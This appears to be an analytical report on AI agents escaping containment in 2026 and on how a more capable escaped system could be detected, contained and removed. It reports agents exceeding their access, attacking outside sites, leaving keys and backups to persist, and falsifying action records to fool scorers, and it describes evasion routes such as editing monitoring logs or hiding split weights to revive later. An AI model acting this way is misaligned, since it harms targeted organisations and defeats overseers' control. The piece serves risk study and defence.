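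AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 of them began looking for weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The researchers later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and found the real server again. Trajectory Labs identified the agents' model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

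*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had been given the task of writing a document about health and fitness. After replacing its working history with a summary, the agent began writing scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. It never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automated monitoring found them.

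| Case | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | Anthropic disclosed them from 30 July |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
| Email scripts | 17 October | Monitoring found them; OpenAI disclosed them on 18 November |
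| Agents probing Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch noticed; the case became public on 16 November |

The targets were sometimes the first to notice. By 19 June, the administrator of a German wiki was already deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had written there. The public learned about it in September, when outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But targets can't be relied on to notice. OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and it seems unlikely that all of them already knew.

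The October cases came to light within about a month, faster than most of those from May and June. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which may have helped. However, a list drawn up in November would miss any October escapes that had not yet been found. A list drawn up at the end of July would have missed three of OpenAI's June incidents, which the company did not learn of until August or September.

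The total number of escapes is also unknown. OpenAI is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. An escape that stayed hidden would not be counted, so we should expect a perfect record of recovery among known escapes whether or not every escape has ended.

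### Why people could recover from these failures

The agents' limited aims probably mattered most. They were trying to pass a test, pay for a step in a task or find data for a research question, and had no further use for their access once the run ended. Some of Anthropic's agents tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 continued only after its attempts to abort failed, and an internal research model backed off after compromising unrelated accounts. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

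The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A system trying to avoid removal could have used that access to install hidden backdoors. These agents also collected more credentials, but they used them mainly to search for information about a scorer.

The agents pursued their modest aims aggressively, though. Hundreds of them broke into another company for a test score. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and the agents in the October experiment had instructions never to give up. An agent told to keep pursuing a small goal it can never reach may be nearly as hard to deal with as one with a large goal.

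The agents did make some attempts to persist. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes posts about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When one agent noticed the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". At OpenAI, agents created a permanent account on the package server, and later agents reused the keys earlier ones had left.

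But the agents were preserving information and access rather than themselves. According to OpenAI's chronology of the attack, they took credentials, code and private data, but no model weights. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, though it is an AI-generated summary and weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account. The program the agents planted on Hugging Face's machines only fetched and ran commands. The models that wrote those commands were still at OpenAI, so ending the tests would have left the program with no commands to run.

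Many agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs. Wijk and colleagues describe agents volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their task, because the results would help the others on the board. This willingness could make a group harder to stop, since an agent that expects its run to end can leave tools and keys for the next one. After defenders shut down every agent they can find, they will still have to look for what those agents left.

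The agents' abilities were also uneven. They found previously unknown software flaws but were bad at staying hidden. The June alert came from a crude scan of OpenAI's network, and the July alert followed an outage that the agents caused by overloading the server. The agents also built an elaborate plan around a check that did not exist. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests intended to fool the scorer, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. This matches METR's spring findings about stealth and judgment, and training might remove the weakness that defenders were relying on.

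### Whether growth speed played any part

The escaped agents did not grow more capable in the way described in the takeoff argument. They were taking a test, so their models' weights presumably stayed the same throughout. If AI capability doubled every four months, even a system that kept pace with the rest of AI would have become only 1.09 times as capable during the 15 days of OpenAI's response. If it doubled every ten days, the system would have become 2.8 times as capable.

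The group became more effective because its agents shared what they learned. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. One agent would find a way into a system, another would reproduce it, and hundreds could then use it the same day. This gain resembles an improvement in scaffolding, since it took days and needed no training. It depended on how many agents OpenAI had launched and whether they could communicate, and hardly at all on how fast AI was advancing.

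Development speed may have contributed through training. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. Yoshua Bengio, in an essay that Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that the training had rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't notice a cheat still rewards it. If he is right, OpenAI was teaching its models to cheat for weeks before it understood what they were doing. A company that developed models faster would have trained more of them with the same flawed process in that time.

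The present rate of growth also made the slow response tolerable. With a doubling time of four months, the 58 days from 26 May to 23 July allow about half a doubling, or growth by a factor of 1.4. With a doubling time of ten days, they would allow nearly six doublings, or growth by a factor of about 56. Even if the agents at the start of that faster growth were clumsy, those at the end could have been good at stealth. Slow growth did not stop the July attack, but a response as slow as OpenAI's would have been far more dangerous in a fast takeoff.

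Incident counts have risen more slowly than AI capability. Hindustan Times cites figures from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up 8 per cent from the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Over the same period, the length of task AI could complete more than doubled. The underlying rise in incidents may have been smaller than 8 per cent, because the figures depend on reports and the July attack will have made people more likely to report incidents.

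### Ordinary security failures or a warning of worse

Some people see these incidents as ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI, and much of OpenAI's account supports them. Many of its test environments shared a single credential for the package server. The agents used passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed on the internet, and on 19 July they exploited a flaw that was already public. Staff looked at the 27 June alert and let the test continue. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Anthropic's breaches began with evaluations that should never have had internet access. On this view, better security would have prevented the escapes at any speed of AI progress.

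That is probably right about most of the incidents, but they still aren't reassuring. Competent defenders would have stopped these agents earlier, but unlike an ordinary bug, the agents found new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. And if companies make ordinary mistakes at the present pace of AI development, they will probably also make them in a faster takeoff, when each mistake would do more damage.

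Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within six to twelve months a swarm similar to July's could hold a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is controlled remotely and is hard for the computers' owners to clear. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, that period allows one and a half to three doublings, so the swarm could complete tasks about three to eight times as long as the July agents could.

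The July agents had already done part of what a persistent botnet requires when they took control of dozens of Hugging Face's machines and sent them commands through a public page. But they could not stay once Hugging Face noticed them, and a persistent botnet would have to keep its access after being noticed by many different owners. Human criminals have kept botnets running for years, so it does not take superhuman ability. The agents lacked the necessary stealth, and METR's time horizons are a poor guide to how fast stealth is improving, because nobody tries to remove the model during a METR task.

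If even a persistent botnet's models still ran at an AI company, the company could shut them down and leave the botnet without direction, because ordinary hijacked computers are not powerful enough to run the largest models. No single company could do this to a botnet that ran on a model anyone can download. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

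## How would a more capable escaped system be stopped, and how long would that take?

Once an escaped system runs on computers that its developer doesn't own, the developer cannot end the escape alone. Cloud companies, network operators, governments and perhaps electricity suppliers would have to detect the system, verify what it is, contain it, remove every remaining copy and repair the damage. So far, people have done this only with agents that were barely trying to survive. There seem to be no published estimates of how long the whole sequence would take against a capable system that was trying to survive, and hard figures exist for only a few parts of it.

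### Detecting and verifying the escape

Detection took anywhere from days to months in the 2026 incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies locked things down quickly after the summer's break-outs, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Containment can be much faster than detection. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and within an hour had ended the runs and isolated the machines, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. But the institute controlled those machines, and the hour doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the transfers.

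Verma's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, had already proposed a warning system in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The system borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an attack in advance and then watch for documented cases of them. It has seven signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and six warning levels. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, at Level 3 they recur in ordinary use, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

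The scale has two weaknesses as an alarm for an escape. The Hugging Face attack began in a test but damaged another company's live systems, so it is unclear whether it belongs near the bottom of the scale or the top. The warning level could also fall as the danger grows, because a system that is better at deception will show fewer signs of it. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials for the security monitoring tool on one of its research clusters. Nobody can say how long it would take to detect a system that used such access to edit the monitoring records.

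To verify an escape, defenders have to establish that an AI system rather than a human criminal is responsible, which model it is, and where it is running. They may have many false leads. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. At one hour per incident, 15 people would need a year to review 30,000 of them. AI reviewers could do it much faster, if the defenders trusted them.

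Governments would also need to know who was responsible before asking other countries for help. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was a key need for shaping the international response. A government that wrongly blamed a rival for the attack could start a conflict with a country whose help it needed.

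There is no general estimate of how long verification would take, partly because the standard of proof varies. A developer can end its own test on a suspicion, but Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone shuts down a power grid, and he doubts that such confidence would come quickly.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher divides incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but possible into two kinds, adversarial and accidental. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss, the danger comes from how systems interact. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before a human can intervene.

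Accidental and adversarial losses need different responses because an accidental loss ends when someone breaks the connection between the systems, whereas an adversary adapts. For accidental losses, Gruetzemacher recommends three classes of automatic circuit-breakers that trip early and reset easily. For adversarial ones, he recommends three classes of escalation, in which officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

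| | Adversarial loss of control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the escaped system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a human must approve |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks and denying the system computers, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
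| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries |

Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, and UK AISI's hour is an example of how quickly they can work. Class 1 measures need the cooperation of cloud companies, network operators and governments, and there is no estimate of how long that would take. They also work only if the system depends on infrastructure authorities can reach. If it has spread to household devices, shutting down a cloud company's data centres won't stop it. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall between the two classes, because a system that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many places rather than to two or three.

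An adversarial system is easiest to contain during what he calls the self-exfiltration window. At that point the system is highly capable and has just begun to operate independently, but it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, and it has no copies elsewhere. He calls this window narrow but does not say how long it lasts.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but does not give durations. Interrupting the harm means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. If a system released an engineered virus, for example, switching it off would not end the epidemic. The playbook calls easily contained incidents "deviations". A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. A "strict" loss of control ends in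 human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for the playbook and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Because the scenarios contained so little about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for it as for severity. The results therefore show how costly writers expect these incidents to be, but give no separate evidence on how long it would take to stop them.

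The playbook's case for planning does not depend on those estimates. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more and more access and authority, until some have enough to cause a loss of control as soon as anything goes wrong. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, since a well-intentioned system can still malfunction. They recommend broad emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, and limits on what each system can access and what it may do without permission.

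### Measures with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice once Class 0 measures were no longer enough. He assumed that a hostile system had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent threat to the US government and to people in general.

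The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear weapon far above the ground. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. But the field from each explosion exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the data centres could survive while the pulse crippled the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

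He considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Routing.** Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI system could avoid the problem by using the numerical addresses directly.
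- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting every connection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world, and private cables and satellites would still carry some data.

The one-day delay for domain names is one of the few durations anybody has given, and it is too short to matter much. Even if the system's capability doubled every ten days, it would grow by only 7 per cent in a day. Getting a dozen organisations in four countries to act together could take much longer. A shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial plants, and it would only slow the system's spread. People would then have to hunt for the copies without the internet.

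Vermeer thinks specialised AI has a better chance, though the idea is highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the escaped system was using and use up its computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the system's copies. The hunter could openly use whole data centres, whereas the escaped system would have to steal its computing power. However, the hunter might need as much independence as its target to compete, and people might then lose control of it too. Developers would also have to build it from a model they trusted, so it could be useless if the escaped system were far more capable than the trusted models.

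Vermeer's pessimism applies only to the late stage he chose to examine. He deliberately left out plans that countries agree on in advance and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He concludes that governments should do much more of their coordination before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

### Removing the remaining copies

If people restore the networks and power while a copy of the contained system survives, they bring back the original danger. It may even be worse, because the system has observed how they respond.

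Gruetzemacher describes how a system could prepare for containment by dividing its weights among thousands of household devices and leaving behind a small program that can read the news. When the reports suggest that the authorities are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the weights and gives the model a prompt that the system wrote for itself. The revived system might run very slowly.

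Defenders would have to find every copy of the system. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding all of ten copies. With 1,000 copies, they would miss ten on average, and their chance of finding every copy would be about 1 in 23,000. The number of copies a system makes before containment could therefore matter more than how capable it is.

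Nobody has estimated how long removal would take or explained how defenders would know they had finished. OpenAI's clean-up in early July, against agents with modest aims, failed within days. The surest method Gruetzemacher mentions is to leave the networks disconnected and replace the equipment. He thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has already come close to threatening human survival. He would use hunter/killer AI for removal rather than containment, because it cannot immediately cut off the electricity and computers that an escaped system needs.

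### Recovering from the response

Recovery can take a lot of work even after a short attack by agents that didn't try to stay. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express. There is no estimate of how long recovery from Class 1 and Class 2 incidents would take, and the response itself would cause much of the damage. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains could collapse if digital infrastructure failed for days, and that Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

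This damage grows as long as the containment lasts, so a slow search for copies makes recovery harder. The growing damage also creates pressure to restore the power before the search is complete. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether legitimate government survives and people remain free to change course afterwards. A government that restored the power quickly by taking permanent emergency control of every network would fail that test.

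### Slow decisions and fast growth

Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class of containment is that the harm from the incident should be about as great as the harm from the measure, or greater. In a simple version, officials should act if

chance that the threat is real × harm prevented > harm from the measure

If shutting down the power would do $5 trillion of damage and prevent $100 trillion, it is worth doing at any confidence above 5 per cent. Political leaders would probably demand far more certainty, because the harm from a shutdown is certain and, if it succeeded, nobody could prove it had been necessary. Class 2 measures need approval at the highest political level, and using them against a system that had spread across borders would either require other governments' consent or violate their sovereignty.

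A hypothetical example shows how these delays interact with growth. Suppose Class 0 measures can stop a system up to twice as capable as the defenders' best AI, Class 1 measures up to four times, and Class 2 measures up to 16 times. Suppose also that the whole response takes 8, 20 and 40 days respectively, with most of the difference due to verification and approval. The escaped system starts 30 days ahead and keeps improving, while the defenders' AI does not. The formula for the response window used earlier then gives these results, in days:

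| | Response time | Window if capability doubles every 120 days | Every 30 days | Every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 8 | 90 | 0 | −20 |
| Class 1 | 20 | 210 | 30 | −10 |
| Class 2 | 40 | 450 | 90 | 10 |

With a doubling time of 120 days, all three classes of measure work and officials can choose the least harmful. With a doubling time of 30 days, it is too late to isolate the system, but shutting down networks works with ten days to spare. With a doubling time of ten days, only a power shutdown could stop the system, and officials are ready 30 days too late to use it. Fast growth can therefore make the most extreme measures necessary while leaving too little time to carry them out. The two faster rates are plausible only for a system with access to a very large cluster.

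### Circuit-breakers and physical limits

Officials could use a Class 2 measure much sooner if it were approved in advance. In the example, a power shutdown that took five days instead of 40 would succeed even at the fastest rate. Circuit-breakers need no decision at all during the emergency. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading leaves the safe range. Gruetzemacher says developers and governments could install similar devices for AI now, with little political difficulty. If the device fails or is attacked, it should disconnect the system by default. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing automated shutdown capabilities.

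The main drawback of circuit-breakers is false alarms. A circuit-breaker that checks for danger every hour and wrongly trips once in 10,000 checks will cause a needless shutdown about every 14 months. An AI company could tolerate that in one data centre, but it would be unacceptable in a national power grid. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps with extreme thresholds. A misaligned system could also learn the threshold and stay below it, which is one reason he reserves circuit-breakers mainly for accidental losses of control. An automatic response also depends on detection, so it does not solve the problem Verma raises.

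Physical limits are a more fundamental answer to the argument from speed. Gruetzemacher points out that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical constraints it cannot get around. He suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from computers that humans control, enforced by hardware that no software can override. Large power stations should have a manual shutdown that works whatever their computers do, and restarting them should require two people to be physically present.

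These defences would not weaken as AI improved. A common type of cryptographic key has 2^256 possible values. If a system could try one value with each operation of the large cluster described earlier, or 10^21 every second, it would need more than 10^55 seconds on average to find the right one. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A system 512 times faster would still have no realistic chance. If enough of the world's infrastructure relied on such defences, the defenders' margin would depend much less on their own AI, and an escaped system's growth rate would matter much less too.

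The system could still steal the key or persuade someone to use it. Gruetzemacher accepts this and aims to leave a hostile system with only methods, like persuasion, that might fail or expose it. That might deter some systems from trying, but he also notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a misaligned superintelligence would also stop one obeying a hostile government or a company trying to seize power. With such defences, even models that anyone can download would no longer threaten human survival.

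All of this has to be in place before the escape, which limits how much it can help in a fast takeoff. Someone would have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible and ensure that power stations, robot manufacturers and network operators around the world met them. Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could do that. He also recommends preparing food, medicine and backup power for a shutdown, which would reduce the harm in the rule above and make leaders more willing to act. He thinks this is more politically realistic than slowing AI development, but he says no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

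## Does slower growth always lower the risk?

A slower takeoff gives developers more time to respond to an escape and to learn from smaller failures, but it also gives dangerous systems more time to escape. Suppose AI systems escape once every six months on average, so a 12-month takeoff brings two escapes and a 36-month takeoff brings six. If 30 per cent of escapes were unrecoverable in the fast takeoff and 10 per cent in the slow one, both would bring 0.6 unrecoverable escapes on average. The slower takeoff would lower the risk only if it cut the chance that an escape is unrecoverable by more than a factor of three.

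### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slower growth lowers the risk depends partly on whether the danger comes from the time AI systems spend running or from the advances between them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes this distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk that builds up each month an AI system of a given capability exists, because the system keeps getting new chances to act against its developer. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave.

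Slowing down therefore has two effects. Safety researchers know more by the time AI reaches each level of capability, which reduces both hazards. But AI also spends more months at each level, which adds state hazard. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the two effects in one equation:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- λ is the hazard rate, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet.
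- F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of running a system of capability F.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is how much capability AI gains per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the hazard that remains. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

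In an invented example, h is 0.02, k is 0.3, and capability rises by 0.1 in a month. Without safety knowledge, that month has a state hazard of 0.02 and a step hazard of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, for a total of 0.05. If the same advance takes two months, the step hazard is still 0.03, but the state hazard doubles to 0.04, so slowing down raises the total to 0.07. If safety knowledge had meanwhile halved both hazards, the total would be 0.035, and slowing down would have lowered the risk.

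Hazard adds up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent.

### A scenario with assumed numbers

Gan illustrates the equation with a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed (the AI Futures Project's estimate) and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the final AI system does research ten times as fast as the first on the same chips. Capability therefore rises slowly for about 15 months and covers the upper half of the scale in the last three, which account for three quarters of the total hazard. The monthly hazard rate starts at 0.0047 and ends at 1.2. A rate of 1.2 sustained for a month would mean a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

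In the scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts all later hazard to about 0.36 of what it would have been. Gan derives this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the probability to 40 per cent. The large benefit of a year's delay is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding about safety research.

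Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The other inputs are also judgments, as Gan acknowledges. The 75 per cent figure is high compared with others he cites: the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. Gan's papers date from November 2026 and have not been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

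Gan repeats the analysis with a 36-month takeoff, and nearly all his comparisons go in the same direction as before. But this does not test whether a slower takeoff is safer, because he rescales the hazards so that the longer takeoff also carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The next table tests this by keeping the hazard at each level of capability fixed and doubling the length of every stage. It covers four levels of safety productivity, with the probability of catastrophe in the 18-month takeoff set at 75 per cent in every row.

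| Productivity of safety research | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 75% | 43% |
| Half as high | 75% | 66% |
| A quarter as high | 75% | 77% |
| Zero | 75% | 88% |

The slower takeoff is safer if each month of safety research removes at least about 2.6 per cent of later hazard. Gan assumes that a month removes 8.3 per cent, so the research needs to be only about 30 per cent as productive as he assumes. This threshold depends on his assumption that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard. If all of it were state hazard, the research would have to be slightly more than half as productive as he assumes, while if all of it were step hazard, any useful safety research would make the slower takeoff safer.

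Delay also helps only if more capable systems are more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which slowing down always adds risk because there is no step hazard and state hazard is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then grows over time whatever developers do, and a longer takeoff only adds months of exposure. In the paper's main scenario, danger rises steeply with capability, so delay gives researchers more time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. In that scenario, a common rule for three competing companies would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent.

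### When a month's delay helps

Consider a developer that pauses for a month, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. The pause avoids some hazard later because researchers know more when development resumes. If knowledge grows by m a month and the hazard still ahead is A, a short pause saves about m × A per month. It also adds w, the state hazard of keeping the current system for another month. The delay lowers the risk if

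m × A > w

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. At month 15, a month's delay removes about 0.09 of later hazard but adds 0.05. At the end, it adds 0.6 and there is no later hazard left to reduce. The break-even point, where a delay adds as much hazard as it removes, is month 15.9. If the company moves its research computers to safety work during the pause, knowledge grows faster and the break-even point moves to month 16.7. If all its computers serve customers instead, the break-even point moves to month 14.8.

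According to Gan, this comparison of safety gained with exposure added follows Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It favours early pauses partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. This could happen, for example, if a highly capable system still under human control helps to align its successors. If danger continues after the takeoff, a late pause also protects against that later danger.

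Bostrom gives another reason to delay a pause: safety research may be more productive with stronger models to study. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause. If the final models make safety research three times as productive, pausing immediately is still best, because waiting leaves more of the takeoff unprotected. An immediate pause is also nearly best if half of what researchers learn stops being useful by the end. Under both assumptions together, the best pause starts in month 9.2 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

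The advantage of waiting is small in this scenario, and developers could easily lose it by misjudging the date. If they paused in month 16 or 17, each month of waiting would already be very dangerous. In Gan's model, knowledge loses value gradually, but Yudkowsky expects lessons from weaker systems to fail abruptly at the point where a system can win. If he is right, an early pause would help much less than it does in the model, and the value of a late one depends on whether research on systems just below that point still applies above it.

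### Delay without useful safety research

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI progress at a steady rate raises the total risk. Step hazard, the risk that accrues with progress, adds up to the same amount because AI makes the same advances, while state hazard, the risk that accrues with time, grows because those advances take longer. Gan attributes this distinction to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). In Gan's scenario, limiting the share of computers used for capability research so that the takeoff ends a year later would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

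An early pause can still lower the risk in this case, because developers keep adding chips during the pause and then pass more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels when they resume. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk.

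That result depends heavily on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that hazard might rise more than in proportion to speed, in which case a fast catch-up could add risk. The AI Futures Project and Bostrom also worry that chips that build up during a pause could cause a very fast takeoff once the pause ends. The response window for an escaped system would then be short. For people who worry about escape, it is strange to count this extra speed as a benefit of a pause, even though it reduces exposure in the equation.

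### When AI does the safety research

In Gan's basic model, safety research always adds to safety knowledge. But AI systems may do most of that research, and misaligned ones could do it badly or deliberately undermine it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, modelled this possibility in 2026. Its model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Labour is uncooperative if a thorough later audit would object to it and it tends to make future systems uncooperative too. A single AI system can do both kinds, for example if it misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks.

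Three processes determine how much of the labour is uncooperative. Leakage means that cooperative systems, and people, accidentally produce some uncooperative successors, for example by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training. Detection covers only part of the misbehaviour. Repair fixes some of what developers have detected, by changing the training data or filtering outputs, but not all of it. In simplified form,

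new uncooperative labour = (1 − share repaired) × (leakage + self-reproduction)

EleutherAI starts from reports that monitors catch misbehaviour in about 2.5 per cent of AI work. It guesses that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, so the true figure would be 5 per cent. It estimates leakage at 6.2 per cent and assumes that uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour. At the start, developers have detected and repaired about 28 per cent of misbehaviour.

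When AI does nearly all the work, 100 units of AI labour might include 95 cooperative units and five uncooperative ones. The cooperative units produce 5.9 units of uncooperative labour, and the five uncooperative units reproduce themselves. Repair stops 28 per cent of these 10.9 units, which leaves 7.8, so the uncooperative share rises. It has not risen this way so far because people still do most AI development, and their work dilutes the part that reproduces itself. As the share grows, uncooperative systems also put more work into avoiding detection. In EleutherAI's central case, the share settles at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Its equations imply that detection then covers only about a third of misbehaviour.

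The central path passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much labour to AI development as people do, and passes 20 per cent only after more than five years. EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Among the runs that ended above 20 per cent, the median crossed that line 1.4 years after AI labour matched human labour, the fastest quarter within about five months, and the fastest tenth at around the time the two were equal. These times assume that AI labour doubles every five months.

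Thirty-five per cent of the runs ended well. The chance of a good outcome was 60 per cent if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour matched human labour, and 29 per cent if it was higher. But low observed misbehaviour could not prove that developers were on a safe path, because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

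### How takeoff speed affects repair

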